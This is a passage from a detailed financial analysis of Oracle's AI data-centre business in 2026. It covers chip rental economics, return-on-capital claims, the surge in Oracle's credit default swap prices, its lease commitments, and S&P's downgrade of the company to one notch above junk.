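| 20% higher | $4.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Unchanged | $4.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 25% lower | $3.0 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
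| 50% lower | $2.0 billion | $0.9 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 75% lower | $1.0 billion | −$0.1 billion | −$1.7 billion |

If the rental price fell to half its old level, Oracle would report a loss, but it would still be better off renting out the chips than switching them off. Revenue would cover the rent and power until the price had fallen by about three-quarters. Once the chips wear out or nobody wants them, Oracle has to decide whether to buy new ones for a building it must pay for either way.

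In its July report, summarized by PPC Land (2026), S&P wrote that prices could fall by then because AI developers might fail to raise money, companies might be disappointed with the returns on their own AI spending, and more firms are renting out computing power. SpaceX has leased capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and Meta could start leasing out capacity too. S&P thinks a downturn would hurt Oracle more than the other hyperscalers, partly because the others can use more of their capacity themselves. It also wrote that these risks were not yet affecting the industry's economics.

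The mismatch could also work in Oracle's favor. If buildings with a power connection stay scarce, a company with ten years left on its lease can charge new customers more while still paying the rent set in that lease. Oracle is in effect betting on the price of powered space in the 2030s. Its contract with OpenAI, its largest customer, starts in 2027 and lasts about five years, so Oracle will not know how the bet turned out for that contract until around 2032.

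### What older chips still earn

Renewals have gone well so far. Magouyrk said on the June call that contracts covering 30,500 AI chips came up for renewal in the spring quarter of 2026 (Moomoo, *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*). Just under half of the 59 customers renewed, but they had been renting 92 percent of the chips. Oracle resold most of the remaining chips within the quarter.

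In September Magouyrk reported that when contracts for Oracle's chips came up for renewal over the summer, Oracle renewed them or resold the chips "at a 20% premium to prior contracts". Most of these chips were at least four years old, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Customers were using 97.9 percent of Oracle's AI chips.

This is good evidence against the view that AI chips lose nearly all their value within three or four years. It suggests that the four-year row in the write-off table is too pessimistic, at least while chips are scarce, and it gives some support to the six years in Oracle's model.

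It is weaker evidence about the sites Oracle is building now. The chips that came up for renewal in the spring were about a tenth of the more than 300,000 that Oracle delivered over the summer, and they were spread across dozens of customers. Finding new users for a few thousand chips during a shortage is much easier than replacing the only customer on a campus with room for 400,000 chips. Magouyrk also did not say how many chips the 20 percent figure covered or give the prices in the old contracts. A customer who signed at a steep discount in 2022 could pay 20 percent more and still get a low price.

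### Other protections for Oracle's margin

The storage, ordinary computing and security that AI customers rent along with their chips raise gross profit a little. The October 2025 slides put gross margins outside AI infrastructure at 40 to 80 percent, depending on the type of customer. If these services made up 15 percent of the revenue in the example and earned a 50 percent gross margin, gross profit would rise from $1.28 billion to $1.39 billion. That increase would cover only about a third of the extra interest due at a rate of 8.5 percent instead of 5.5 percent.

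Protection against rising costs could be worth more. Prices for memory and other components have risen sharply. If the equipment in the example cost $12 billion instead of $10 billion and the customer paid the same, the gross margin would fall from 32 to 24 percent. Magouyrk said in June that Oracle agrees to fixed prices only when it already knows its costs. In other contracts, the price moves with the cost of parts, energy and labor. He repeated in September that rising component prices would not change the margin guidance, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Passing on higher costs protects Oracle only as long as its customers can afford to pay them.

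### A return "in the high 20s"

Hilary Maxson, who joined Oracle as chief financial officer in April 2026, came closer than Magouyrk to answering Moerdler. On the June call, an analyst from Deutsche Bank asked how investors should judge returns during such heavy spending. Maxson said that large projects earn a return on invested capital "in the high 20s" once their revenue has fully ramped up. She described it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation:

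(operating profit after tax + depreciation) ÷ total capital expenditure on the project

The figures in Oracle's model project reproduce the result. In a full year, the project has a gross profit of $10.0 billion − $6.4 billion = $3.6 billion. With tax at 20 percent and no overheads, $2.9 billion remains. Depreciation on $25.4 billion of equipment over six years is $4.2 billion:

($2.9 billion + $4.2 billion) ÷ $25.4 billion = 28 percent

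Maxson's 28 percent figure is a legitimate measure of how quickly cash comes back, but it is easy to misread as a rate of profit. It adds back depreciation, which the usual formula for return on invested capital does not. Under the usual formula, the same project returns 11 percent. A project that only recovered its cost over six years, with no profit, would still score about 17 percent on Maxson's measure. Comparing 28 percent directly with an interest rate of 7 or 8 percent therefore makes the project look far better than it is.

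A fairer comparison uses the internal rate of return, the interest rate a lender would earn by paying out the same money at the start and getting the same amounts back each year. Oracle's model project pays out about $25.9 billion, including the early costs, and gets back $7.1 billion a year, a return of about 16 percent a year after tax. That is roughly twice what Oracle's bonds yielded in August. If revenue started a year late, the return would be about 12 percent. Overheads would lower both figures, though Maxson said in September that AI infrastructure needs much less spending on research and sales than software does.

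On its own assumptions, Oracle has a good answer to Moerdler. Maxson added that the return would be even higher if chips last longer than planned or if customers supply their own, since Oracle then invests less. However, the formula counts only spending on equipment and other assets as investment. Rent reduces each year's profit, but the formula leaves out Oracle's obligation to keep paying it after a customer leaves. A site full of customer-owned chips could show a very high return on a small investment, and Oracle could still owe ten years of rent on an empty building if the customer left.

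In *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*, Morningstar also expects Oracle's return on capital to stay above its cost of capital. But its main reason is that customers find it hard to leave Oracle's databases and business software, which supports confidence in the company's overall profits more than in the profits of its AI data centers. Morningstar's valuation assumes that demand for AI stays healthy relative to supply and that Oracle can run its data centers at full capacity.

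### The dispute over margins

Oracle had presented its model project partly to answer a damaging news report. Earlier in October 2025, The Information had reported that Oracle's gross margin on renting out Nvidia's chips was only in the mid-teens, according to TipRanks. Oracle replied that "the actual gross margin across the entire life of the contract is 35%", and its shares rose nearly 4 percent within a minute, according to a later TipRanks article. The shares fell as much as 8.2 percent the next day. Fortune (2025) linked the fall to doubts about how quickly Oracle could supply the data centers, and quoted a Bank of America analyst on shortages of land, buildings, energy and chips.

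The two margins can both be right. The Information described what Oracle was earning at the time, when new sites already had costs but little revenue, while Oracle described what it expects to earn over a whole contract. The difference is large enough to decide whether the sites are worth building. With the same revenue and equipment but a 15 percent gross margin, the model project's internal rate of return would fall from about 16 percent to 7 percent, about what Oracle's bonds yielded in August. The project could then pay its lenders' interest but would leave shareholders almost no return for their risk.

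Another way to see the difference is to ask how long customers must pay full price before the $10 billion of equipment in the earlier example has paid for itself, including interest:

| Gross margin | At 5.5% interest | At 8.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 15% | 5.2 years | 5.8 years |

A five-year contract is enough to cover the cost of the equipment at a 32 percent margin, but at 15 percent Oracle would need renewals to recover its money. In both cases, the interest rate matters less than the margin.

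Alex Haissl of the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn, which had told clients to sell Oracle shares in September 2025, still recommended selling in August 2026. He told Ranganathan that investors were assuming the data centers would open on time and then deliver the revenue and profits, but that his firm was "much more cautious about the economics". He also thought Oracle's projections for its high-margin cloud services were ambitious.

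Much of the disagreement is over whether Oracle's capacity will be full, at the contracted price, for about six years after it buys the chips. Late buildings, empty halls, chips that age quickly and renewals at lower prices all reduce the number of full-price years. Oracle's supporters think the mid-teens margin was a start-up problem that will disappear as sites fill. Redburn's case holds only if delays and weaker prices keep reducing those years. Alternatively, a finished site may cost more to run than Oracle modeled, in which case filling the halls would not raise the margin to 35 percent.

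Oracle's accounts do not yet show whether the data centers earn more than they cost to finance. Maxson said in June that the company-wide gross margin had fallen by about 5 points in fiscal 2026. It fell again over the summer. She attributed the decline to the cost of opening new sites and to the growing share of infrastructure, which earns thinner margins than software. That shift would lower the company-wide margin even if every AI site earned exactly 35 percent. Maxson suggested watching the operating margin, which had held steady at about 42 percent. It is a better guide to the business as a whole, but it also excludes interest. In July, S&P still described the economics of an individual AI site as opaque.

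Free cash flow will be a better test, because Oracle calculates it after deducting interest. In October 2026 the company forecast $30 billion of free cash flow for the year ending May 2029, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow by 2029* (Dina, 2026). Reaching that figure would be strong evidence that the first customer contracts are profitable, but OpenAI would not have to decide whether to renew for about another three years.

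## Late March 2026: the price of insuring Oracle's debt reaches its 2008 level

On 11 March 2026, the day after Oracle reported strong results, insuring its debt for five years with credit default swaps cost about 152 basis points a year. On Friday, 27 March, the price reached 198.58 basis points during trading, a rise of about 30 percent in twelve trading days. The 198.58 figure comes from ICE Data Services, in a Bloomberg report summarized by GMT8 Press (2026).

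### The March record

Oracle's swaps had last cost that much in December 2008, during the financial crisis. Bloomberg reported while the market was still open that the price would be a record if it held until the close. It slipped a little, and ICE's closing price for 27 March was 198.18 basis points, according to Zhao (赵) in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. TechSpot put the 2008 peak at 198 basis points, and a social media post quoted by Kass (2026) in *Oracle Is a Canary in the Coal Mine* put it at about 197.8. The price therefore set a record at the close as well as during the day.

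The price did not close higher until 17 July, when it reached 198.23. The post Kass quoted compared the July price with the 2008 peak first, which could suggest that the March record held only intraday.

The price exceeded its 2008 peak by only about 0.4 basis points, or $400 a year for every $10 million insured. ICE's records begin in late 2008, according to Thairath Online's *Is Oracle Facing a Crisis?* (2026), so the swaps may have cost more earlier in the financial crisis. Saying that the price matched its 2008 peak is therefore safer than calling it the highest ever.

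The table shows how the price reached its 2008 level. The figures for late 2025 come from two Bloomberg stories republished by Treasury & Risk, and the figure for the start of 2026 comes from Long (龙), *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*.

| Date | Basis points | Type of price | Data provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | about 198 | Peak | ICE Data Services |
| November 2025 | 111 | During trading | ICE Data Services |
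| 11 December 2025 | 141 | During trading | ICE Data Services |
| Start of 2026 | 144 | Not specified | LSEG |
| 27 March 2026 | 198.58 | During trading | ICE Data Services |
| 27 March 2026 | 198.18 | Close | ICE Data Services |

### What the price implies about default

At 198.58 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $199,000 a year. Traders can estimate a rough probability of default from this price by calculating the probability at which the seller of the insurance would break even.

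Suppose an investor insures $100 of debt. The seller receives $1.99 a year. If Oracle defaulted, its bonds would still be worth something, and traders commonly assume 40 cents on the dollar, so the seller would have to pay $60. The seller breaks even on average if the chance of default in a year, multiplied by $60, equals $1.99. In general:

yearly default rate = price ÷ (1 − recovery rate) = 1.9858 percent ÷ 0.6 = 3.3 percent

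The standard contract lasts five years. A company can default only once, so multiplying 3.3 percent by five would slightly overstate the total. The usual formula allows for this and assumes that the yearly rate stays the same:

five-year probability = 1 − exp(−5 × 0.0331) = about 15 percent

The same calculation gives about 12 percent for the price on 11 March.

The result depends on the assumed recovery rate. If bondholders got back 60 percent of their money, the same price would imply a 22 percent chance of default, because the seller of the insurance would lose less in a default. At a recovery of 20 percent, it would imply 12 percent. Oracle's recovery rate could be high because its software business would still be valuable after a default, or low because it has few data center buildings that creditors could sell.

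Even with the right recovery rate, the formula overstates how often companies like Oracle default. The seller risks losing $60 to earn $2 a year, and the loss would probably come when the seller's other investments were also doing badly. Few people would take that risk just to break even on average, so sellers charge extra. The formula counts this extra charge, called a risk premium, as additional default risk.

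An index of many companies shows the size of the problem more clearly. On 9 March, insuring the debt of 125 investment-grade North American companies through an index cost 55 basis points. At that price, the formula gives an average 4.5 percent chance of default over five years, which would mean five or six defaults among the 125 companies. Investment-grade companies have defaulted much less often than that.

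Nobody can directly observe how much of the price of insuring Oracle's debt was risk premium. If half of it was, the five-year probability of default would be about 8 percent instead of 15. The change in the price is more informative than the level, but the price can also rise because sellers charge more for the same risk.

### Who buys the insurance

Most buyers expected Oracle's swaps to become more expensive if investors lost confidence in AI, which would let them sell at a profit, according to Treasury & Risk's November article. They did not expect Oracle to default. An investor who bought protection on $10 million of debt at 152 basis points on 11 March paid $152,000 a year. By 27 March, the same protection cost nearly $199,000 a year. Even if Oracle never missed a payment, the investor could sell the same protection to someone else and lock in the difference of about $47,000 a year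 for up to five years, worth roughly $200,000 in total at the time.

Some of these buyers wanted to bet against AI spending, while others owned technology shares and wanted protection if the shares fell. Oracle's swaps suited both groups because the company was tied to OpenAI and Stargate. It also had weaker credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet, so its swaps were likely to react more to bad news. Matt Schrager of TD Securities said "liquidity begets liquidity", meaning that heavy trading made the swaps easier to buy and sell, which attracted more traders.

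Banks bought swaps to hedge their construction loans for Oracle's data centers, according to AllMind's summary of a Bloomberg story. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a developer whose only tenant will be Oracle. If Oracle defaulted and stopped paying rent, the bank could lose much of the loan, but a swap on $100 million of Oracle's debt would make up for some of the loss. At the 27 March price, the swap would cost about $2 million a year.

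The swap is only a partial hedge because it pays out only if Oracle defaults, so it would not help if the developer went over budget or the site had no power. But it is useful to a bank that has more Oracle-related loans than it wants and cannot sell them. Several banks were in that position by April, according to the Wall Street Journal's report on data center loans. If they were already buying swaps in March, some of the rise in the swap's price came from banks hedging their loans to Oracle's landlords rather than from new worry about Oracle's own bonds.

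Bondholders are the third group. Oracle had about $120 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other company outside banking, according to GMT8 Press. Many funds try to match or beat that index, so they hold a lot of Oracle debt. A nervous fund could sell, but many of the bonds had lost value, so selling meant taking a loss. Buying swaps let the fund keep its bonds and reduce the risk.

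Investors can also buy a bond and a swap together, as Morgan Stanley's analysts recommended in the autumn of 2025. If the bond pays more for credit risk than the swap costs, the investor keeps the difference and is largely protected against default. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) compared the two prices for Oracle and Meta. Oracle's five-year bonds paid as much as 50 basis points more than its swaps cost, and as much as 18 basis points less. The gap varied about twice as much for Oracle as for Meta.

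Both prices should reflect the same risk that Oracle will default, so differences this large must come partly from who is buying and selling. A surge in demand for insurance can raise the swap price without moving bond prices much. Something like this may have happened in late March, when BondbloX reported that Oracle's swaps had passed 198 basis points, their highest ever, while its dollar bonds were "trading stable". One of those bonds, due in 2045, yielded 7.2 percent.

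### The size of the market

By the end of March, more money was riding on Oracle's swaps than on those of any other company in the world. The clearing and data company DTCC, whose records cover about 98 percent of credit default swaps, publishes the totals. DTCC's *Market Intelligence* (2026) gives these figures for the week that ended on 27 March:

| Company | Net amount insured | Change in a year |
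|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $6.0 billion | +466% |
| Bank of America | $5.9 billion | −1% |
| Barclays | $4.5 billion | +53% |
| Citigroup | $3.9 billion | +27% |
| SoftBank (15th) | $2.7 billion | +26% |

The net amount subtracts the protection each investor has sold from the protection it has bought. Without that subtraction, the 1,872 Oracle contracts add up to a gross amount of $23 billion. The net amount is the better guide to what sellers could lose. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds recovered 40 percent, sellers would owe about $3.6 billion.

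Most of the list is normally banks. Apart from Oracle, SoftBank was the only company in the top fifteen with a central role in building AI data centers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were absent, which supports the view that investors were using Oracle to trade on AI as a whole.

The net amount of the swaps rose from about $1.1 billion in March 2025 to $4.9 billion at the end of the year, and then by another 22 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to about $6 billion. That was still less than 5 percent of the $134.6 billion Oracle owed in bonds and other borrowings at the end of February. A fairly small number of investors can therefore set a price that the press quotes as the market's opinion of the company.

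### How much of the rise was about Oracle?

March 2026 was a bad month for almost everyone who had lent money to companies. The United States began military action in Iran on the weekend of 28 February, and the price of Brent crude oil rose from under $73 a barrel on 27 February to more than $119 at one point on 9 March (Edmonds 2026, *Fixed Income Monthly Report*). The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by 0.32 percentage points in two weeks as investors worried that expensive oil would raise inflation. Higher yields make new debt more expensive for every borrower, especially one planning to borrow as much as Oracle.

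Investors rushed to protect themselves, trading almost $4.5 trillion of the main American and European swap indices in the first quarter, 36 percent more than the previous record, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The index of investment-grade North American companies moved by an average of 2.2 basis points a day in March, after averaging 0.7 since the previous May. Companies were also selling a lot of new debt, including $50 billion of bonds from Amazon in a single week. Bloomberg's *Credit Contagion Channels Open Up as War Escalates* (2026) warned that so much new debt could sharply raise borrowing costs now that buyers were more cautious.

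But prices in the wider market rose much less than Oracle's. The table uses closing prices for Oracle where available. The market figures come from ION Analytics, Kamakura's *The Credibility Risk in Credit* (2026), Informa Connect's *Volatility Spikes On Oil Anxiety* and FundResearch's *Shock, Then Repricing*. The market figures for bonds are the extra yield over government debt.

| Basis points | Before | After | Rise |
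|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's swaps, since the March results | 152 (11 March) | 198 (27 March) | 30% |
| Oracle's swaps, since the start of 2026 | 144 | 198 (27 March) | 38% |
| Swaps on junk-rated North American companies | 316 (end of December) | 373 (2 April) | 18% |
| US junk bonds | 312 (end of February) | 342 (27 March) | 10% |
| US investment-grade bonds | 84 (end of February) | 89 (end of March) | 6% |

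Comparing Oracle's swaps with other companies' debt gives a rough estimate of how much of their rise was due to the war. The extra yield on junk bonds rose 10 percent in March. If Oracle's swaps had risen by the same proportion since the results, they would have gone from 152 to 167 basis points, about a third of the actual rise. The extra yield on bonds rated around BBB, as Oracle is, rose only 6 basis points that month, about an eighth of Oracle's rise. General conditions could explain about half of the rise in Oracle's swaps since the start of the year, judging by the swaps of junk-rated companies.

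These shares are approximate because the dates do not match exactly and the 11 March price of insuring Oracle's debt followed a fall on good news. Some of the later rise reversed that fall. But in each of these comparisons, at least half of the increase came from something that did not affect most other companies.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt reached the record on Friday 27 March largely because of the war, although it would have been far below the record without the earlier rise. It rose by 7.9 basis points that day, or about 4 percent. The investment-grade index moved by an average of 2.2 basis points a day that month, which was also about 4 percent. Oil rose by more than $5 on 27 March to nearly $100 a barrel, and shares and junk bonds both fell. Crusoe announced Microsoft's lease in Abilene the same day, but the bad market is enough to explain Oracle's move.

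Oracle's swap price looks more unusual in March 2026 than in December 2008, when insuring debt was expensive for nearly every company because the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed three months earlier. In March 2026 the general cost of insuring corporate debt was below its peaks in 2022 and April 2025, according to Treasury & Risk. Yet swaps on Oracle, which still had investment-grade ratings, cost nearly as much as the extra yield on the average bond rated BB, the highest category of junk, which was 218 basis points.

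### Oracle's own risk or AI's

The part of the increase that the war doesn't explain could reflect worry about Oracle in particular or about every company that borrows to build AI. The evidence from other technology companies is mixed. At the end of February, despite record borrowing for AI, the cost of swaps on BBB-rated technology companies was close to its lowest in ten years, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

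Investors were more worried about companies that depended on AI construction. SoftBank's swaps reached about 355 basis points on 5 March, the highest in eleven months, after S&P lowered its outlook on the company to negative. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026) reported that SoftBank had just invested another $30 billion in OpenAI. On 27 March, CoreWeave, a company that borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, was among the worst performers in the junk swap index, according to Informa Connect.

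In the Bloomberg report of 27 March, John Lloyd, global head of credit at the investment firm Janus Henderson, called Oracle's swaps a key indicator of AI risk in the credit market. He thought the price had risen mainly because of how much borrowing AI infrastructure would need, and did not see the rise as a negative judgment on Oracle's underlying business.

The makeup of the market supports Lloyd's view. Many buyers wanted protection against a fall in AI in general, and they bought Oracle's swaps because those were the easiest to trade. Oracle had also just had a good quarter, and nothing in its March results would justify a 30 percent rise in the price of insuring its debt over the following two weeks.

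But the amount of borrowing is hard to separate from the condition of the borrower. Oracle's fundamentals include its debt, its lease commitments and its dependence on OpenAI. Investors worried only about AI borrowing in general could also have bet on it cheaply through the swaps of BBB-rated technology companies. They chose Oracle because they thought it would suffer more than the others if AI spending disappointed. Lloyd's explanation works best for the short-term moves, while Oracle's finances explain why its swaps were already so much more expensive than those of the other large cloud companies.

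Other investors pay for these swaps, but high swap prices can lead investors to ask for a higher yield on new Oracle bonds. S&P Global found that Oracle's bond and swap prices had repeatedly converged after diverging. Oracle did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026, which gave it some time, but its landlords could face higher rates sooner.

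## June to August 2026: $260 billion of leases and a downgrade to the edge of junk

On 10 June 2026 Oracle reported record sales and profit for its fiscal year, and its shares fell 10 percent. Sales and earnings in the spring quarter had beaten forecasts, but Oracle's spending plans alarmed investors. The company planned up to $95 billion of capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, while analysts had expected about $72 billion, according to interactive investor's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* (2026). A month later S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk.

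### The fiscal 2026 results and the plan for fiscal 2027

Revenue for the year to 31 May grew 17 percent to $67.4 billion. Cloud infrastructure revenue was $5.8 billion in the final quarter, up 93 percent from a year earlier, its fastest growth in at least two years. The contracted backlog rose by $85 billion in three months to $638 billion. Oracle said most of the increase came from contracts in which customers supply the chips or pay for them in advance.

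Cash from operations rose 54 percent to $32.0 billion. This included $4.6 billion in customer prepayments for equipment, all from the spring quarter, the first time such prepayments made up a visible amount. Without them, the increase would have been 32 percent. Free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion, slightly better than the negative $24.7 billion Oracle reported for the twelve months to February.

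Oracle may spend $95 billion in fiscal 2027 and expects customers to repay up to $25 billion of it. If they repay the full amount, Oracle would pay about $70 billion itself, close to what analysts had expected it to spend in total. That would make the plan less alarming than the $95 billion figure suggests, but customers would have to repay more than five times as much as in fiscal 2026.

Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion during the fiscal year, including the $20 billion of ordinary shares it had authorized in February. It did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. The table gives a rough estimate of whether this plan would cover Oracle's cash needs, using S&P's forecast of free cash flow and the dividends and debt repayments in Oracle's accounts.

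| Fiscal 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities at the start | $31.9 billion |
| New shares and debt | +$40 billion |
| Free cash flow, S&P's forecast | −$42 billion |
| Dividends on ordinary shares, at the fiscal 2026 rate | −$5.8 billion |
| Borrowings due within the year | −$7.2 billion |
| Left at the end | about $17 billion |

On these figures, Oracle could pay its bills for the year, but it would use nearly half of its cash and would probably have to raise more money in fiscal 2028.

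### What $260 billion of leases amounts to

Oracle had about $260 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun, according to its annual report of 22 June. The total had grown by $12 billion since November. Oracle had signed more than that in new leases, but leases on finished buildings drop out of the total and move onto the balance sheet. The value of property under operating leases on the balance sheet rose from $13.1 billion to $29.7 billion in a year.

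In November, Oracle expected the leases to begin by fiscal 2028, according to TechRadar. By May, some were due to begin as late as fiscal 2029.

If the leases run for 17 years on average, Oracle will owe about $15 billion of rent a year once they have all begun, more than three times the interest it recorded in fiscal 2026. Analysts discount later payments because rent due in the 2040s is less of a burden than rent due next year. At a rate of 6 percent, $260 billion in equal payments over 17 years is worth about $160 billion when the leases begin, more than Oracle's $129.5 billion of bonds and other borrowings. Adding the $38 billion of liabilities for leases already running brings the lease total to roughly $200 billion.

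Oracle should earn revenue from the same buildings, of course, though its customers have signed for far fewer years than it has.

### Why S&P cut the rating

S&P had given Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025 and took a year to act on it. In its report of 9 July 2026, it admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" the AI business needed. Its forecasts for fiscal 2027 changed as follows, according to PPC Land:

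| S&P's forecast for fiscal 2027 | Earlier | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $60 billion | $90 billion to $95 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$24 billion | nearly −$42 billion |
| Leverage | 4.8 | about 4.5 |

S&P attributed most of the extra spending to more expensive components and new contracts. Even so, its leverage forecast had improved because Oracle had sold $5 billion of preferred stock and was planning to sell ordinary shares. But forecast leverage was still above 4, the most S&P would accept for a BBB rating.

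S&P also thought Oracle's business was becoming riskier. Cloud infrastructure, which needs far more investment than software, brought in 27 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected it to bring in almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028. The agency repeated its earlier worry about OpenAI, which now accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog.

The new rating came with a stable outlook, meaning that S&P did not expect to change it soon. On a call with investors on 13 July, S&P's analysts described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade". They conceded that Oracle's financial ratios were not those of an investment-grade company, but kept its investment-grade rating because they expected it to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts" and wanted to give it time to prove its case.

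Koharki (2026), who teaches accounting at Purdue University, judged the rating too generous in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. He noted that S&P itself called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility and said it kept "playing catch up" with the company's spending. He also found an apparent error in S&P's forecast that Oracle's debt would rise by 412 percent between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271 percent. That would require Oracle's average interest rate to fall by more than a quarter while its finances got worse.

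The mismatch probably has a simpler cause. Oracle owed about $76 billion in May 2022, and a 412 percent rise would bring that to roughly $390 billion, three times its borrowings in May 2026. S&P's debt figure must therefore include leases, and companies record the cost of most building leases as rent instead of interest. Koharki's broader objection is harder to answer. The rating depends on cash Oracle has yet to earn, from a business S&P says it cannot forecast with much confidence beyond 2027.

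### Why leverage can be 3.6 or 4.3

S&P says it could cut the rating again if it expects leverage to stay above 4.5. Andrew Chang, its analyst, put the figure at 3.6 in May and expects it to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years, according to Ranganathan. Oracle's reported numbers already give a higher figure than 3.6:

EBITDA = $20.6 billion operating profit + $7.6 billion depreciation + $1.7 billion amortization = $29.9 billion

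$129.5 billion ÷ $29.9 billion = 4.3

The difference comes from how S&P measures debt and earnings. It generally subtracts a company's spare cash from its debt and adds lease liabilities. It also adds two expenses back to earnings: share-based pay, because the company pays it in shares, and rent, because S&P already treats the leases as debt. The next table approximates these adjustments from Oracle's accounts and is not S&P's own calculation. The $3 billion of rent in the last row is an assumption.

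| Step | Debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | $129.5 billion | $29.9 billion | 4.3 |
| Subtract cash and securities | $97.6 billion | $29.9 billion | 3.3 |
| Add leases that have begun | $135.6 billion | $29.9 billion | 4.5 |
| Add back share-based pay of $4.8 billion | $135.6 billion | $34.7 billion | 3.9 |
| Add back rent of $3 billion | $135.6 billion | $37.7 billion | 3.6 |

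So Oracle's large cash balance made the ratio look better in May. As Oracle spends that cash, S&P's measure of its debt will rise even if the company borrows nothing more.

PPC Land wrote that S&P also counts the $260 billion of future leases as debt. S&P cannot have included the full amount in its May figure, because leverage would then have been around 10 or more. It presumably adds each lease when it begins, which would help explain why it expects leverage to rise while earnings grow.

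The gap between the expected peak of 4.4 and the limit of 4.5 is very small. At the EBITDA Oracle reported for fiscal 2026, it is worth:

0.1 × $29.9 billion = $3.0 billion of debt

Oracle spent $5.7 billion more on capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 than it had forecast, although customers' prepayments covered much of the excess. The margin should be larger in dollars by the time leverage peaks, because EBITDA is growing. If EBITDA were $50 billion, the margin would be $5 billion. In either case, debt about 2 percent higher than S&P expects, or EBITDA about 2 percent lower, would eliminate the margin.

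S&P's condition for a downgrade is that leverage stays above 4.5, so a brief rise would not be enough. S&P could also downgrade Oracle if it stopped believing that the company was on a path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or if it took a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry. It thinks an upgrade is unlikely within two years and would want leverage near 3.5 first.

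### Moody's and Fitch have not followed

Neither of the other two agencies had downgraded Oracle by 6 December 2026. Both confirmed their ratings on 2 November, when Oracle was preparing to sell $10 billion of bonds. But Oracle had said in June that it expected no more debt that year.

| Agency | Rating and outlook | What it has said about leverage | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB-, stable | Could downgrade if it stays above 4.5 | Downgraded on 9 July |
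| Moody's | Baa2, negative | Could approach 5 temporarily | Confirmed on 2 November |
| Fitch | BBB, stable | Would act if it stayed above 3.5, or above 4 including rent | Confirmed on 2 November |

Moody's has had a negative outlook on Oracle since July 2025, although it said then that the AI business could bring "dramatic growth and solid profitability", according to *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). Moody's figure of 5 is a forecast from February 2026, when it kept the rating, so it was evidently willing to accept a short peak. In November Moody's put Oracle's leverage at more than 4, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Moody's kept the negative outlook because of the size of the spending, uncertainty about funding and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI.

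Fitch's patience is more surprising because its limit is the lowest of the three. Even after adding back share-based pay, Oracle's reported figures for May give a ratio of 3.7. But Fitch's condition also requires leverage to stay high, and Fitch calculates the ratio in its own way. It is in effect overlooking the next two years because it trusts its forecast for fiscal 2029. It expects revenue to exceed $180 billion that year, capital expenditure to fall sharply and free cash flow to turn clearly positive, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Fitch was also reassured by Oracle's cash of more than $37 billion and its gradual repayment schedule, with only about $10 billion due in fiscal 2028.

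### What a junk rating would change

A downgrade to junk would most immediately limit who can own Oracle's bonds. In July, Oracle had $117 billion of debt in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds, more than any company outside finance except Amazon (Stanciuc 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). If Oracle dropped out of the index, funds that track the index would have to sell its bonds, as would funds whose rules forbid junk. Other investors would offer less, knowing that these funds had to sell.

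One more cut by S&P would not trigger all of this. Bloomberg's index uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so Oracle would stay in it until Moody's or Fitch also rated it junk, which would take a two-step cut by either agency. But individual funds and loan contracts have their own rules, and some may go by the lowest rating.

Borrowing would also cost more, though Oracle's own interest bill would rise slowly because most of its bonds pay a fixed rate until they mature. If a junk rating added one percentage point to the interest rate on the $7.2 billion of borrowings due in fiscal 2027 and on $20 billion of new debt, Oracle would pay about $270 million more a year, or 6 percent of the interest it recorded in fiscal 2026.

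Oracle's landlords are more exposed to higher interest rates, because they have to replace their construction loans within a few years. One extra percentage point of interest on the nearly $80 billion of project loans for Oracle's sites in Texas, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Michigan would cost about $800 million a year. The landlords would pay this at first, but they would ask for higher rent on any new lease.

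Some contracts refer directly to Oracle's rating. Ranganathan gives two examples, the $14 billion of debt for the Michigan site and a $10 billion credit line. The interest rate on the credit line depends on the rating. If Oracle had borrowed the full $10 billion and a downgrade raised the rate by, say, a quarter of a percentage point, Oracle would pay an extra $25 million a year, a small sum for a company of its size.

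Other clauses could hurt Oracle more. If a downgrade led to demands for collateral, Oracle would need extra cash just when lenders were becoming less willing to supply it. Oracle also warns in its annual report that a downgrade could make it ineligible to contract with certain customers. A downgrade could limit its access to commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to cover everyday needs. S&P's July decision lowered Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3, a grade that few buyers of commercial paper accept. Oracle had reduced its use of this market by $2.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so losing access would hurt it less.

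### Shares, bonds and swaps up to early August

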